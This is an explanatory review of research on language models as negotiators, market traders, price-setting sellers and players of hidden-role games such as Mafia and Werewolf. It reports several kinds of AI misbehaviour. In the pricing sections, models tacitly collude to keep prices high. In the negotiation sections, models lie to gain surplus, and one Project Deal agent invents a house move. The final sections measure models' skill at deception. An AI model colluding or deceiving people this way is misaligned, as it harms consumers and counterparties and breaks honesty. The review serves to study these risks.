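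The program's hidden type consists of its limit (the worst price it will accept), its urgency, and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive).

The program opens with a price and then moves part of the way towards its limit in each round. For example, a selling program that has a limit of 60, last asked for 90 and concedes 30 per cent of the difference asks for 81 next and then 74.7, apart from some random noise. It concedes more when it is urgent, and less when it is aggressive or the model has just made a large concession. It never accepts a price beyond its limit, but it becomes more likely to accept other offers as they improve and the deadline approaches. GPT-5.2 puts the program's moves into words but can't change them.

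Each of 13 models played 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. In a third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides, and the models almost never agreed on a price. The table covers the other two thirds. It includes nine of the models and a simple rule that moves 30 per cent of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer.

| | Agreement rate | Share of surplus when they agreed | Share of surplus overall |
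|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 99.3% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| **GLM-5.1** | 95.1% | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 98.2% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 99.8% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 99.7% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 99.2% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 99.4% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| **Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro** | 99.9% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| **Rule: concede 30 per cent** | 99.9% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
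| **GPT-4o-mini** | 52.2% | 0.36 | 0.19 |

With a surplus of 40, Claude Opus 4.6 would earn about 28 per negotiation and Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, about 21, although Doubao reached a deal slightly more often. Doubao concedes faster. When it made the opening offer as seller, it finished in 2.1 rounds on average, compared with 5.0 for GLM-5.1. The benchmark doesn't penalize delay, so settling quickly doesn't raise a model's score. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, often walked away from deals that would have benefited it.

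GPT-5.4's average is clearly low, but the example Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate its weak style is wrong. In it, GPT-5.4 has a cost of 17.8 and sells at 29.72 to a buyer whose limit is 29.7. By those figures it captured practically all of the surplus, but Zhang and colleagues report that it captured practically none.

The ranking was similar with price data for 831 Amazon products, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across 11 models. It differs from the ranking in GENSTRAT's card games, where GPT-5.4 was among the best players and Gemma 4 was only average. In bargaining, Gemma 4 did clearly better than GPT-5.4. Newer models didn't always do better. Claude Opus 4.7 scored below Opus 4.6 by more than the margin of error.

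Small differences per deal can add up. The *TERMS-Bench* project page describes a version with running costs, in which a model starts with $100 and negotiates with suppliers over 50 periods. The five strongest of seven models finished with averages of $380 to $443. GPT-4o-mini finished with about $21 and went bankrupt in half of its sessions. Each model had only four sessions, so these figures are rough.

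### Why more information doesn't help much

Some of the programs send messages that reflect their stance, while others follow the same pricing rules but send neutral messages. A good negotiator should earn at least as much with the informative messages, since it could ignore them. All 13 models earned less with the informative messages, by 0.9% to 6.3% of the surplus, and the difference was statistically significant for nine of them.

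Zhang and colleagues suggest that models concede too much to friendly opponents and react badly to pressure. In a separate test with three models, removing the messages raised each model's share by about 0.03 to 0.04, although only one gain was statistically significant on its own. This supports the idea that the wording does harm, but doesn't show which kind of message is responsible. The harm may be smaller in practice. With the Amazon data, the loss from informative messages shrank for every model, typically by 0.04, perhaps because the models had a real market price to go by.

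In each round, the models also reported what they believed about the opponent's limit, urgency and stance. For every leading model, the average error in these beliefs stayed level or grew over the ten rounds, mostly because of poor guesses about stance. This may be partly a selection effect, because easy negotiations end early and the averages for later rounds come mainly from hard ones. A model could therefore learn during each negotiation without the average improving.

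More accurate beliefs about the opponent don't guarantee better offers. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of the 13 models but won only a middling share of the surplus. The researchers also gave some models the probabilities that a perfect statistician would assign to each opponent type, but this helped little. Either the models can't turn probabilities into good offers, or the opponent's behavior leaves too much uncertainty about its limit.

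Another experiment told two models progressively more about the opponent. The table shows their share of the surplus when the opponent sent no messages.

| What the model knew | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the offers** | 0.558 | 0.201 |
| **Also how the programs work** | 0.610 | 0.165 |
| **Also which kind of program it faced** | 0.608 | 0.141 |
| **Also its urgency and stance** | 0.636 | 0.145 |
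| **Also its limit** | 0.967 | 0.182 |

Knowing the other side's limit matters far more than anything else. A model that knows the limit only has to offer a price just inside it, which GPT-5 did almost perfectly. GPT-4o-mini could state the limit correctly but still didn't use it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulty lies in acting on accurate beliefs, but this describes only GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 had difficulty when it didn't know the limit.

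### Delay and loss-making contracts

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) had models negotiate both a quantity and a total payment, so it could test whether the two sides find the best contract. A negotiation over price alone can't test this, because every sale creates the same surplus. The goods cost the seller 30 each to produce, and the buyer resells them at 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 or 40 units, and the seller considers both equally likely.

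The best order equals average demand, because an extra sale earns 30 and an extra unsold unit loses 30. If demand is high and normally distributed, an order of 80 creates an expected surplus of about 2,160, compared with about 1,795 for an order of 60. Two models that agree on 60 therefore lose 17 per cent of the possible surplus, whatever payment they choose.

The benchmark for good play is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This is a form of Nash equilibrium for games with private information, in which players also update their beliefs correctly from each other's moves. If the buyer moves first, its order reveals its demand and the seller accepts in round one. If the seller moves first, a high-demand buyer accepts its offer, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. Agreement therefore takes 1.25 rounds on average.

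Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated with copies of themselves, in 2,160 negotiations altogether. The table groups the models by capability, three to a group.

| | Agreement rate | Rounds | Joint efficiency | Efficiency after discounting | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagship models** | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| **Mid-tier models** | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
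| **Baseline models** | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| **Equilibrium** | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

More capable models found better contracts but took longer, and their advantage disappears once delay reduces the value of a deal. Delay alone removed between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible surplus, but this loss depends heavily on the experiment's discount factors, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 per round. At a discount factor of 0.95, the same average delay would remove between 8 and 9 per cent. Liang and Xu call the discounted results a stress test, since a round between two models takes only seconds.

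The paper attributes the delay partly to sellers' opening offers, which averaged 60.5 units. That is about halfway between the best quantities for high-demand and low-demand buyers, so it suited neither. When buyers opened, they asked for close to the best quantity: 77.8 units with high demand and 41.6 with low demand. But these negotiations took about as long, at 2.97 rounds compared with 2.99 when sellers opened, so arguments over the payment probably explain much of the delay.

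A loss-making contract leaves at least one side worse off than no deal, as would have happened if the buyer in the first example had paid 105. The prompts included an instruction to reject such contracts, but 36.2 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in one, as did 20.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third baseline model, was only 2.9 per cent. Most of the losses came from buyers who agreed to pay more than they could expect to earn from resale.

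Of the three baseline models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason at length before it answers. This suggests that reasoning prevents such mistakes, but the other two are also the oldest models in the experiment. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort shortened its negotiations without significantly changing the quality of the contracts or the division of the surplus. GPT-5.2 already achieved 98.2 per cent of the possible surplus, so it had little room to improve.

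Reasoning also costs money, and a better deal may not be worth the added cost. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) examined this trade-off in several languages. The trade-off matters most for small purchases, where even a large improvement in a model's share is worth little.

### Models against trained negotiators

Comparing models with people is useful because a model can fall well short of a mathematical benchmark and still bargain better than the person it replaces. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on exercises from a business-school negotiation course. In one exercise, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate several terms of a job offer, and both can gain by conceding the terms that matter less to them.

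Twenty-three pairs of students achieved 87 per cent of the possible joint surplus on average. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96 per cent, while two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80 per cent, significantly less than the students. Claude's result rose to 90 per cent with a harness that kept track of the other side's preferences and planned each round. None of the models did significantly worse than the students when using this harness.

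Students also negotiated directly with GPT-5. When they sold it a property, GPT-5 captured 60.3 per cent of the surplus, averaged over 68 negotiations with and without the harness. Some of this advantage may come from its role, since GPT-5 was always the buyer and Zhu and colleagues didn't have students negotiate this sale with each other for comparison.

In a second job negotiation, students captured 53.8 per cent and GPT-5 with the harness captured 46.2 per cent. Over 40 negotiations, that difference could be due to chance. The students had just received coaching on this kind of problem. Together, the results suggest that GPT-5 was at least roughly as good as trained students, although the students all came from one business school and had only modest incentives.

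GPT-5 captured 52 per cent of the surplus in TERMS-Bench when its opponent sent messages, less than most of the newer models tested. So a model doesn't seem to need exceptional bargaining skill by 2026 standards to beat students on price, though bargaining with programs may take different skills from bargaining with people.

### What prompts and tactics change

Instructions can greatly affect a model's results. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic method to improve GPT-5's prompt in TERMS-Bench. The final instructions were to open aggressively, concede in small and shrinking steps, and accept early only when an offer was already good. GPT-5's average score rose from 0.674 to 0.776, and it reached fewer deals.

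The researchers stress that this closed only 38 per cent of the gap to a reference program that knows how the opponents work. But the score also includes negotiations in which no deal was possible, where a model gets full marks for walking away. Assuming GPT-5 always walked away from these, its share of the surplus in the remaining negotiations rose from about 0.51 to about 0.66. That increase is roughly as large as the difference between Doubao and Claude Opus 4.7 in the main table. Much of the ranking may therefore reflect how models bargain by default rather than how well they can bargain.

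The largest test of prompts was a competition between negotiating agents. Liang and Xu report that 286 people wrote the agents' instructions and that the agents played 182,812 negotiations. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.5 to score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmer agents were more successful, while more dominant agents claimed more of the value in the deals they reached.

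Both results can hold if warmth helps an agent reach deals. For example, with a surplus of 40, an agent that wins 25 in 60 per cent of negotiations averages 15, while one that wins 20 in 90 per cent averages 18. But the results are correlations, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. TERMS-Bench can't show whether warmth itself helps, because its programs respond to a model's prices and not to its tone.

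A prompt can also state how patient an agent should be. In an experiment by Liang and Xu, buyers got 71 per cent of the surplus when the prompts described the buyer as much more patient than the seller, and 40 per cent when they described the reverse. The equilibrium shares are 91 and 13 per cent, so the results shifted in the predicted direction but stayed closer to an even split. Both sides knew the stated levels of patience. A company that secretly told its agent to be patient might gain less, because the other side would have no stated reason to give way.

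Lying seems to help only a little. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to detect lies in negotiations between different models. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to capture more of the surplus, but a model that always lied would get only an estimated 3 percentage points more against an opponent that never did. Lies were often more common when price was the only issue, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 50 per cent in those negotiations and 23 per cent in those with several issues.

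## What happens when models trade and compete in markets?

When buyers and sellers both use language models, those with weaker models may get worse deals. Sellers' models can also harm customers by jointly keeping prices high. Researchers have studied the first problem mostly in negotiations between pairs of models and the second in simulated price competition.

### Does the stronger model take more?

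*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, tests language models in three games, in which players divide a set of items, negotiate a diplomatic accord, or decide together which projects to fund (participatory budgeting). The thesis measures a model's capability by its rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

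The thesis compares results with a fair outcome, because a model can earn more than its opponent without exploiting it. In the first two games, the fair outcome is the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the players' gains over having no deal. If two players divide $40, the product is largest at $20 each (400, compared with 375 for a split of $25 and $15). In the budgeting game, the fair outcome is Lindahl cost sharing, in which players pay in proportion to what a project is worth to them. If a project costs 90 and is worth 100 to one player and 50 to the other, they pay 60 and 30.

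Higher-rated models generally earned more in all three games. They most clearly took more than a fair share when dividing items and negotiating accords. When money was scarce in the budgeting game, results depended more on whether the players could coordinate.

A paper version by Zhang, Chen and colleagues covers more than 5,000 games and over 30 models. It finds that stronger models increase the total gain but also take more of it from weaker opponents, so a weaker player may end up better or worse off. Suppose two weak models create a surplus of 30 and get 15 each. If a stronger opponent raises the surplus to 40, the weaker player gets 16 if the opponent takes 60 per cent, but only 12 if it takes 70 per cent. A larger thinking budget did not reliably improve a model's bargaining. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also reports that more capable models don't always get better results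 when players' interests conflict strongly.

The general trend is more trustworthy than the comparison between games, because the thesis lists treaty bargaining among the games with the clearest exploitation, while the paper says capability gaps affect it less than they affect the other two games. But the trend can't show what makes a model bargain better, because LMArena ratings also reflect what people like in a chat, and higher-rated models tend to be newer.

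An experiment by Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), *The Automated but Risky Game*, comes closer to isolating the effect of model size. Models haggled over the prices of real electronics, vehicles and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Six versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, negotiated with each other and with DeepSeek R1. Larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers.

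The researchers also paired DeepSeek R1, one of the strongest of their nine main models, with weaker ones. The table covers 39 negotiations in which every pairing reached a deal.

| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail price | Change in amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek R1** | DeepSeek R1 | 6.1% | – |
| **Qwen2.5 14B** | DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| **GPT-3.5** | DeepSeek R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
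| **DeepSeek R1** | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |
| **DeepSeek R1** | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |

A weak seller lost much more than a weak buyer, partly because of the set-up. Even R1, buying from itself, got only 6 per cent off the retail price, so a weak buyer who paid full price couldn't do much worse.

The fall of up to 14 per cent is in the sale price, not in profit as Zhu and colleagues describe it, and the loss of profit is probably far larger. If a product retails for $100 and costs the seller $80, raising the discount from 6.1 to 17.4 per cent cuts the profit from $13.90 to $2.60, a fall of 81 per cent. However, the weak models in the study are very old, so the gap between two current models may be much smaller.

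### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of using a weaker model to trade real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee had a budget of $100. The employees' agents then advertised, haggled and made deals in the workplace chat program Slack, without consulting them.

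Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. The participants later exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus runs, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Anthropic estimates from all 782 deals in the four runs that the same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller's agent and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer's. These differences are 12 to 13 per cent of the average price, which was about $20. People represented by Opus also made about two more deals each. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

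Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the differences are unlikely to come from the people or their belongings. But the agents chose which deals to make, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have done better partly by finding better opportunities. The price estimates could then overstate its advantage in haggling. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. These averages cover different items, so they are a poor measure of the gap.

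Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is even-handed, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Participants also ranked the four sets of results without knowing which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results.

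That difference could be due to chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out that most people would prefer what Opus got them. The participants could also compare several outcomes, while a customer in an ordinary market would see only one and find a disadvantage harder to notice.

In Project Deal, participants said in their own words how they wanted their agents to behave, and telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to sales or prices. Better instructions did help GPT-5 in TERMS-Bench, but an automatic search found them.

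A stronger model isn't always worth its cost. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) scores models by what they earn minus what they cost to run. In one of its games, two firms each choose how much to produce, and higher total output lowers the price. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.8 in this game, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 65.7. The largest version of IBM's Granite 4.1 scored 48.6, compared with 63.0 for the smallest.

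### Overspending and taking the first offer

An agent can also lose money through simple mistakes. Zhu and colleagues told buyers never to exceed their budgets and sellers never to sell below cost. Qwen2.5 7B went over budget in 11.8 per cent of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9 per cent as a seller. The rates for DeepSeek R1 were 1.7 and 0.5 per cent. GPT-4o judged from the conversations whether the two sides had agreed and at what price, so a few of these violations may be recording errors.

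Some buyers paid more than the retail price when they had money to spare. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions to reveal it only if necessary. The seller then asked for a price close to the budget, and the buyer accepted. Other buyers, especially Qwen2.5 7B with a low budget, kept haggling after the seller had named a final price, until they reached the 30-round limit.

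Buyers with large budgets also got discounts up to 9 percentage points smaller. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents settling as soon as they can afford the price. Part of the difference would arise anyway, though, because a buyer who can't afford the retail price can only buy at a discount.

Choosing between sellers creates further problems. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents represent customers and others represent businesses. A customer might want a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, messages some of them, receives proposals and pays for one.

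The best models got customers close to the best possible result, but only when search worked ideally. Their results got much worse as the market grew. Every model also tended to accept the first proposal it received, which gave reply speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A business in such a market has little reason to cut prices if it can reply sooner instead.

Sellers may learn to exploit such habits. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research in which platforms and sellers, without any agreement between them, learned to take advantage of biases in shopping agents, which left consumers worse off.

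### How sellers' models keep prices high

Competing sellers can all earn more if none undercuts the others. Economists call this tacit collusion when sellers do it without communicating. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models do it, and a 2026 revision added a newer model.

In the main experiment, two sellers offer similar but not identical products that cost 1 each to supply. Both choose a price at the same time, for 300 periods. If they charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first seller sells

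*q*₁ = 100 × exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

units and earns (*p*₁ − 1) × *q*₁. A seller who raises its price loses some customers to its rival and others who decide to buy nothing.

In the Nash equilibrium of a single period, both sellers charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92 for each. The table shows the profits the formula gives at these two prices, with the first seller's profit listed first.

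| | Seller 2 charges 1.92 | Seller 2 charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 charges 1.92** | 34, 34 | 12, 37 |
| **Seller 1 charges 1.47** | 37, 12 | 22, 22 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which customers pay more when the sellers cooperate. If one seller charges 1.92, the other can earn the most in that period, about 41, by charging about 1.66. If the rival would then charge 1.47 forever, undercutting is more profitable only when the chance of another period is below about 40 per cent. A seller that cares about long-run profit therefore has a good reason to keep its price high, provided the rival would retaliate.

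Each seller's model, GPT-4 in the main experiment, was given its own costs but not the demand formula. Before each choice, it received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the rival also being a language model. The two sellers could communicate only through their prices.

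Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. Both encouraged the model to explore different strategies. One included a warning not to do anything that would "undermine profitability". The other included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. With the reminder, prices over the last 50 periods averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the warning, prices were higher, sometimes above 1.92, and profits came close to those of a monopoly.

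A shopkeeper could write either prompt without any thought of fixing prices. When the two sellers had different prompts, both charged more than the competitive price, but the one whose prompt mentioned selling more earned the higher profit. Sellers who choose prompts by their results might therefore move away from the version that led to the highest prices. Prices would still be above the competitive level, since two sellers with the other prompt charged an average of 1.69.

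The same thing can happen in auctions. Fish and colleagues had two models bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same amount to both. In equilibrium, each bids the full value and makes no profit. Models told in their prompt that lower bids mean higher profits often bid well below the value and made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of it. The average was only 0.6 per cent for models told that higher bids win more often.

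### Do the models fear a price war?

The models may have set high prices partly to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, Fish and colleagues classified 221 as expressing a desire to avoid one. To test whether such statements affect prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by an average of 0.039. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038.

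They also erased the model's other notes each time, but this can't explain why the two sentences moved prices in opposite directions. The experiment is much better evidence than the notes alone that the model's written plans influence its prices. The effects are small, though, compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

The evidence that the models punish undercutting is weaker. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower, a model with the first prompt charged only about 0.01 less in the next period. By the same estimates, its price would fall by only about 0.02 in total if the rival's price stayed low. If a seller cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and its rival responded this mildly, the seller would earn about 39, more than the 34 it earned before. A large, sudden cut might provoke a stronger response than the average one estimated here. If it would not, the high prices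 in these runs depended more on the models' caution about price wars than on a real threat of one.

### Does collusion survive in less tidy markets?

Newer models show the same tendency. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with the first prompt, and prices averaged 1.79. That is 71 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, though the researchers describe it as about halfway. Profits rose by only 43 per cent of the possible increase, perhaps because some sellers charged more than the monopoly price. The researchers report elsewhere that Claude and Gemini models also tend to charge more than the competitive price, to varying degrees.

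Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used DeepSeek R1 in a similar pricing game to test whether prices stay high when the sellers differ. The table shows how far above the competitive level prices ended up.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two short-sighted models** | about 0% |
| **Two patient models** | 22% |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 10% |
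| **One with more data than the other** | 7% |
| **One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning** | 8% |
| **One large model (32B), one smaller (14B)** | 21% |
| **Three patient models** | 36% |
| **Four patient models** | 11% |
| **Five patient models** | 3% |

The prompts made models patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods. The model with less data had less access to its rival's past prices, so it couldn't reliably tell when the rival had undercut it. Q-learning is an older method in which a program learns by trial and error which prices are profitable. According to Keppo and colleagues, Q-learning programs don't recognise a language model's attempts to coordinate on a high price.

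The same model charged the competitive price when only immediate profit mattered, which is good evidence that its high prices are not just a fixed habit of naming large numbers. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, telling GPT-4 that earlier profits are better than later ones made practically no difference (1.685 compared with 1.689). That instruction was much weaker than a short time horizon, and it may even have drawn the model's attention to the future.

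Adding sellers helped customers only once there were at least four. Three sellers took longer than two to settle on high prices, but their prices ended up further above the competitive level. This gap may look worse partly because the competitive price itself usually falls when a third seller enters.

A difference in model size did not help customers either. The larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed, so both sellers gained and customers paid more. In a negotiation, by contrast, a capability gap hurts the weaker model's user.

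Stronger competition between products doesn't necessarily prevent collusion. When two sellers offer identical goods, the cheaper one gets all the customers, so each has a much stronger incentive to undercut the other. Standard learning programs often end up at competitive prices in such markets. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that agents modelled on those of Fish and colleagues can still keep prices high, but that the outcome depends on how sellers set up their agents and which competitors they face.

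The main objection to all these experiments is that the markets are too simple. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leaves out many complexities of real markets. Prices stayed high when they added small random changes in demand or made one product better than the other. But the experiments have a fixed set of sellers who can see each other's past prices, and neither condition may hold in real markets. High profits can attract new competitors, and the effect almost disappeared with five sellers.

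The games' simplicity may also hide some risks, because the sellers can't talk to each other. Fish and colleagues point to a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs, in which models that had other ways to communicate used them to collude.

### What real markets add

Companies have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. These uses are too recent to have produced much public data, so the best field evidence concerns older pricing software. A 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, cited by Keppo and colleagues, found that profit margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted such software. That fits the laboratory result that a mix of pricing methods weakens collusion, although language models may behave differently.

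In a real market, nobody knows the exact competitive price, because demand keeps changing and sellers don't publish their costs. A high price may reflect collusion, expensive supplies or a popular product. Researchers can compare similar places with and without the software, as in the petrol study, but the companies decide when and where to adopt it, and they may choose places where they already expect to raise prices.

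Researchers have more control in trials such as Project Deal because they can assign the models at random. These trials also reveal problems that don't appear in games with stated payoffs. A buyer in a laboratory game knows what each product is worth, while the agents in Project Deal had to infer it from an interview of less than 10 minutes. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another made up a recent house move while arranging for someone to spend a day with a dog.

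However, the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and at least one told Claude that it was important to seem nice. Anthropic did not try to make the market especially competitive. Companies that stood to gain from exploiting other people's agents might try much harder to do so, for example by tricking an agent into revealing its user's limit.

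## Can models deceive, and catch deception, in games of hidden roles?

Lying is optional in a negotiation and seems to gain a model little, but some players in a social deduction game have to mislead the rest to win. These players hide their roles, and the others try to identify them from what everyone says and does. Most studies of language models in social deduction use one of three games.

In Werewolf, also called Mafia, the werewolves know one another and secretly kill a player each night. One villager, called the seer or detective, secretly learns a player's role each night. During the day, the survivors talk and then vote to remove a suspect. The villagers win by removing every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they equal or outnumber the villagers.

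Avalon divides the players into a Good majority and an Evil minority, and only the Evil players know who is on which side. The players choose a team for each of up to five quests, and every team member secretly votes for the quest to succeed or fail. The quest fails if any member votes for failure. Good wins after three successes and Evil after three failures. In Among Us, crewmates carry out tasks while impostors kill them one by one, and the survivors hold meetings to vote out suspects.

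Win rates in these games are hard to interpret. An impostor may win because it lied well, because the crew reasoned badly, because a crewmate with good evidence failed to persuade the others, or because the rules favour impostors.

### Separating the skills in Mini-Mafia

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) simplifies the game so that each role needs mainly one skill. Mini-Mafia has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The three survivors then exchange messages for two rounds and vote to arrest someone. The detective knows who the mafioso is and has to disclose it convincingly, the mafioso has to deceive, and the villager has to detect which of them is lying.

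If the detective and the mafioso vote for each other, the villager's vote decides the game, so a villager who tosses a coin gives the mafioso a 50 per cent chance of winning. This baseline would be higher if all three players voted at random, because the mafioso would then escape arrest two thirds of the time.

Ten models played 14,000 games in all. Costa and Vicente summarise the results with a formula for *p*, the mafioso's chance of winning:

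ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *v* × (*m* − *d*).

Here *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at disclosing, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. If *m* and *d* are equal, *p* is 50 per cent. If *d* is 1 higher than *m*, *p* is 27 per cent for a villager with *v* = 1 and 12 per cent for one with *v* = 2. For combinations of models left out of the calculation, the predicted win rates were typically off by about 9 percentage points. Some of that error is chance, since each combination played only 100 games.

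Costa and Vicente call *v* detection, but it measures how readily a villager sides with the more convincing player, honest or not. A high *v* therefore hurts the villager when the mafioso is more convincing. If the mafioso is ahead by 1, a villager with *v* = 2 loses 88 per cent of games, compared with 73 per cent for a villager with *v* = 1.

The table gives simpler scores, calculated from the published win counts. Each score is the share of 500 games that a model won in a role, while the same five models took turns in the other two roles. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

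| | As mafioso (deceiving) | As villager (detecting) | As detective (disclosing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V3.1** | 40% | 71% | 71% |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 37% | 72% | 72% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 36% | 54% | 71% |
| **Grok 3 Mini** | 35% | 84% | 73% |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 28% | 58% | 74% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 27% | 56% | 50% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 20% | 56% | 23% |

Grok 3 Mini is clearly the best detector, but the other first places are much less certain. Costa and Vicente name GPT-5 Mini as the strongest discloser, though it leads Grok by only 1 point, and the four best deceivers are also too close to rank.

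A model that is good at one of the three skills isn't always good at the others. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the better models at deceiving and disclosing, but as a villager it did little better than a coin toss. In one game, it wrote that it was leaning towards believing the detective, then voted to arrest her.

Even the best deceiver won only 40 per cent of its games, less than it would have won against a villager who tossed a coin. Knowing the truth evidently gives the detective an advantage, provided the detective uses it. As detective, GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round of discussion in 99.8 per cent of its games, while Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9 per cent of its games.

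A villager's score depends heavily on its partner, which an ordinary win rate would not show. Claude Opus 4.1 won 93 of 100 games as villager when GPT-5 Mini played the other two roles, but 43 of 100 when Mistral 7B did.

Deception scores also depend on the prompt. Costa and Vicente replaced their prompt of about 800 words with a 12-word one, and the models' scores under the two prompts correlated at only about 0.5. A caption in the paper calls the rankings "highly consistent", which overstates the agreement. Speaking order also matters. Detectives won 71.7 per cent of the games in which they spoke last, compared with 64.6 per cent overall.

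### Counting lies statement by statement

Because a win doesn't show which statements were lies, *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had models judge every public statement in eight-player games of Werewolf. The speaker privately reported whether the statement was deceptive, and the other players rated how suspicious they found it. The paper reports that werewolves deceived in 31 per cent of their turns and that observers judged 52 per cent of statements correctly.

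These figures are unreliable. In the detailed results, werewolves labelled 76 per cent of their statements deceptive (56 of 74), and ordinary villagers labelled 71 per cent of theirs deceptive (107 of 150). Villagers have little reason to lie, so the models probably counted caution and hedging as deception. The detailed results also cover only 324 statements. At the stated average of 32.4 per game, these would come from 10 games, not the 100 the paper reports.

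The speakers called about 70 per cent of all statements deceptive, so an observer who always answered "deceptive" would have done better than the real observers. Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that omissions escape notice more easily than fabrications, but their observers flagged more of the omissions (57.5 per cent) than of the fabrications (40.1 per cent).

One result is more useful because it doesn't rely on the speakers' own labels. Suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52 to 62 per cent during a game, while suspicion of ordinary villagers stayed at about 45 per cent. The players became somewhat better at telling the two apart, though the werewolves still won 70 per cent of games. The paper doesn't name the model that played, so the result can't be compared with other models' results.

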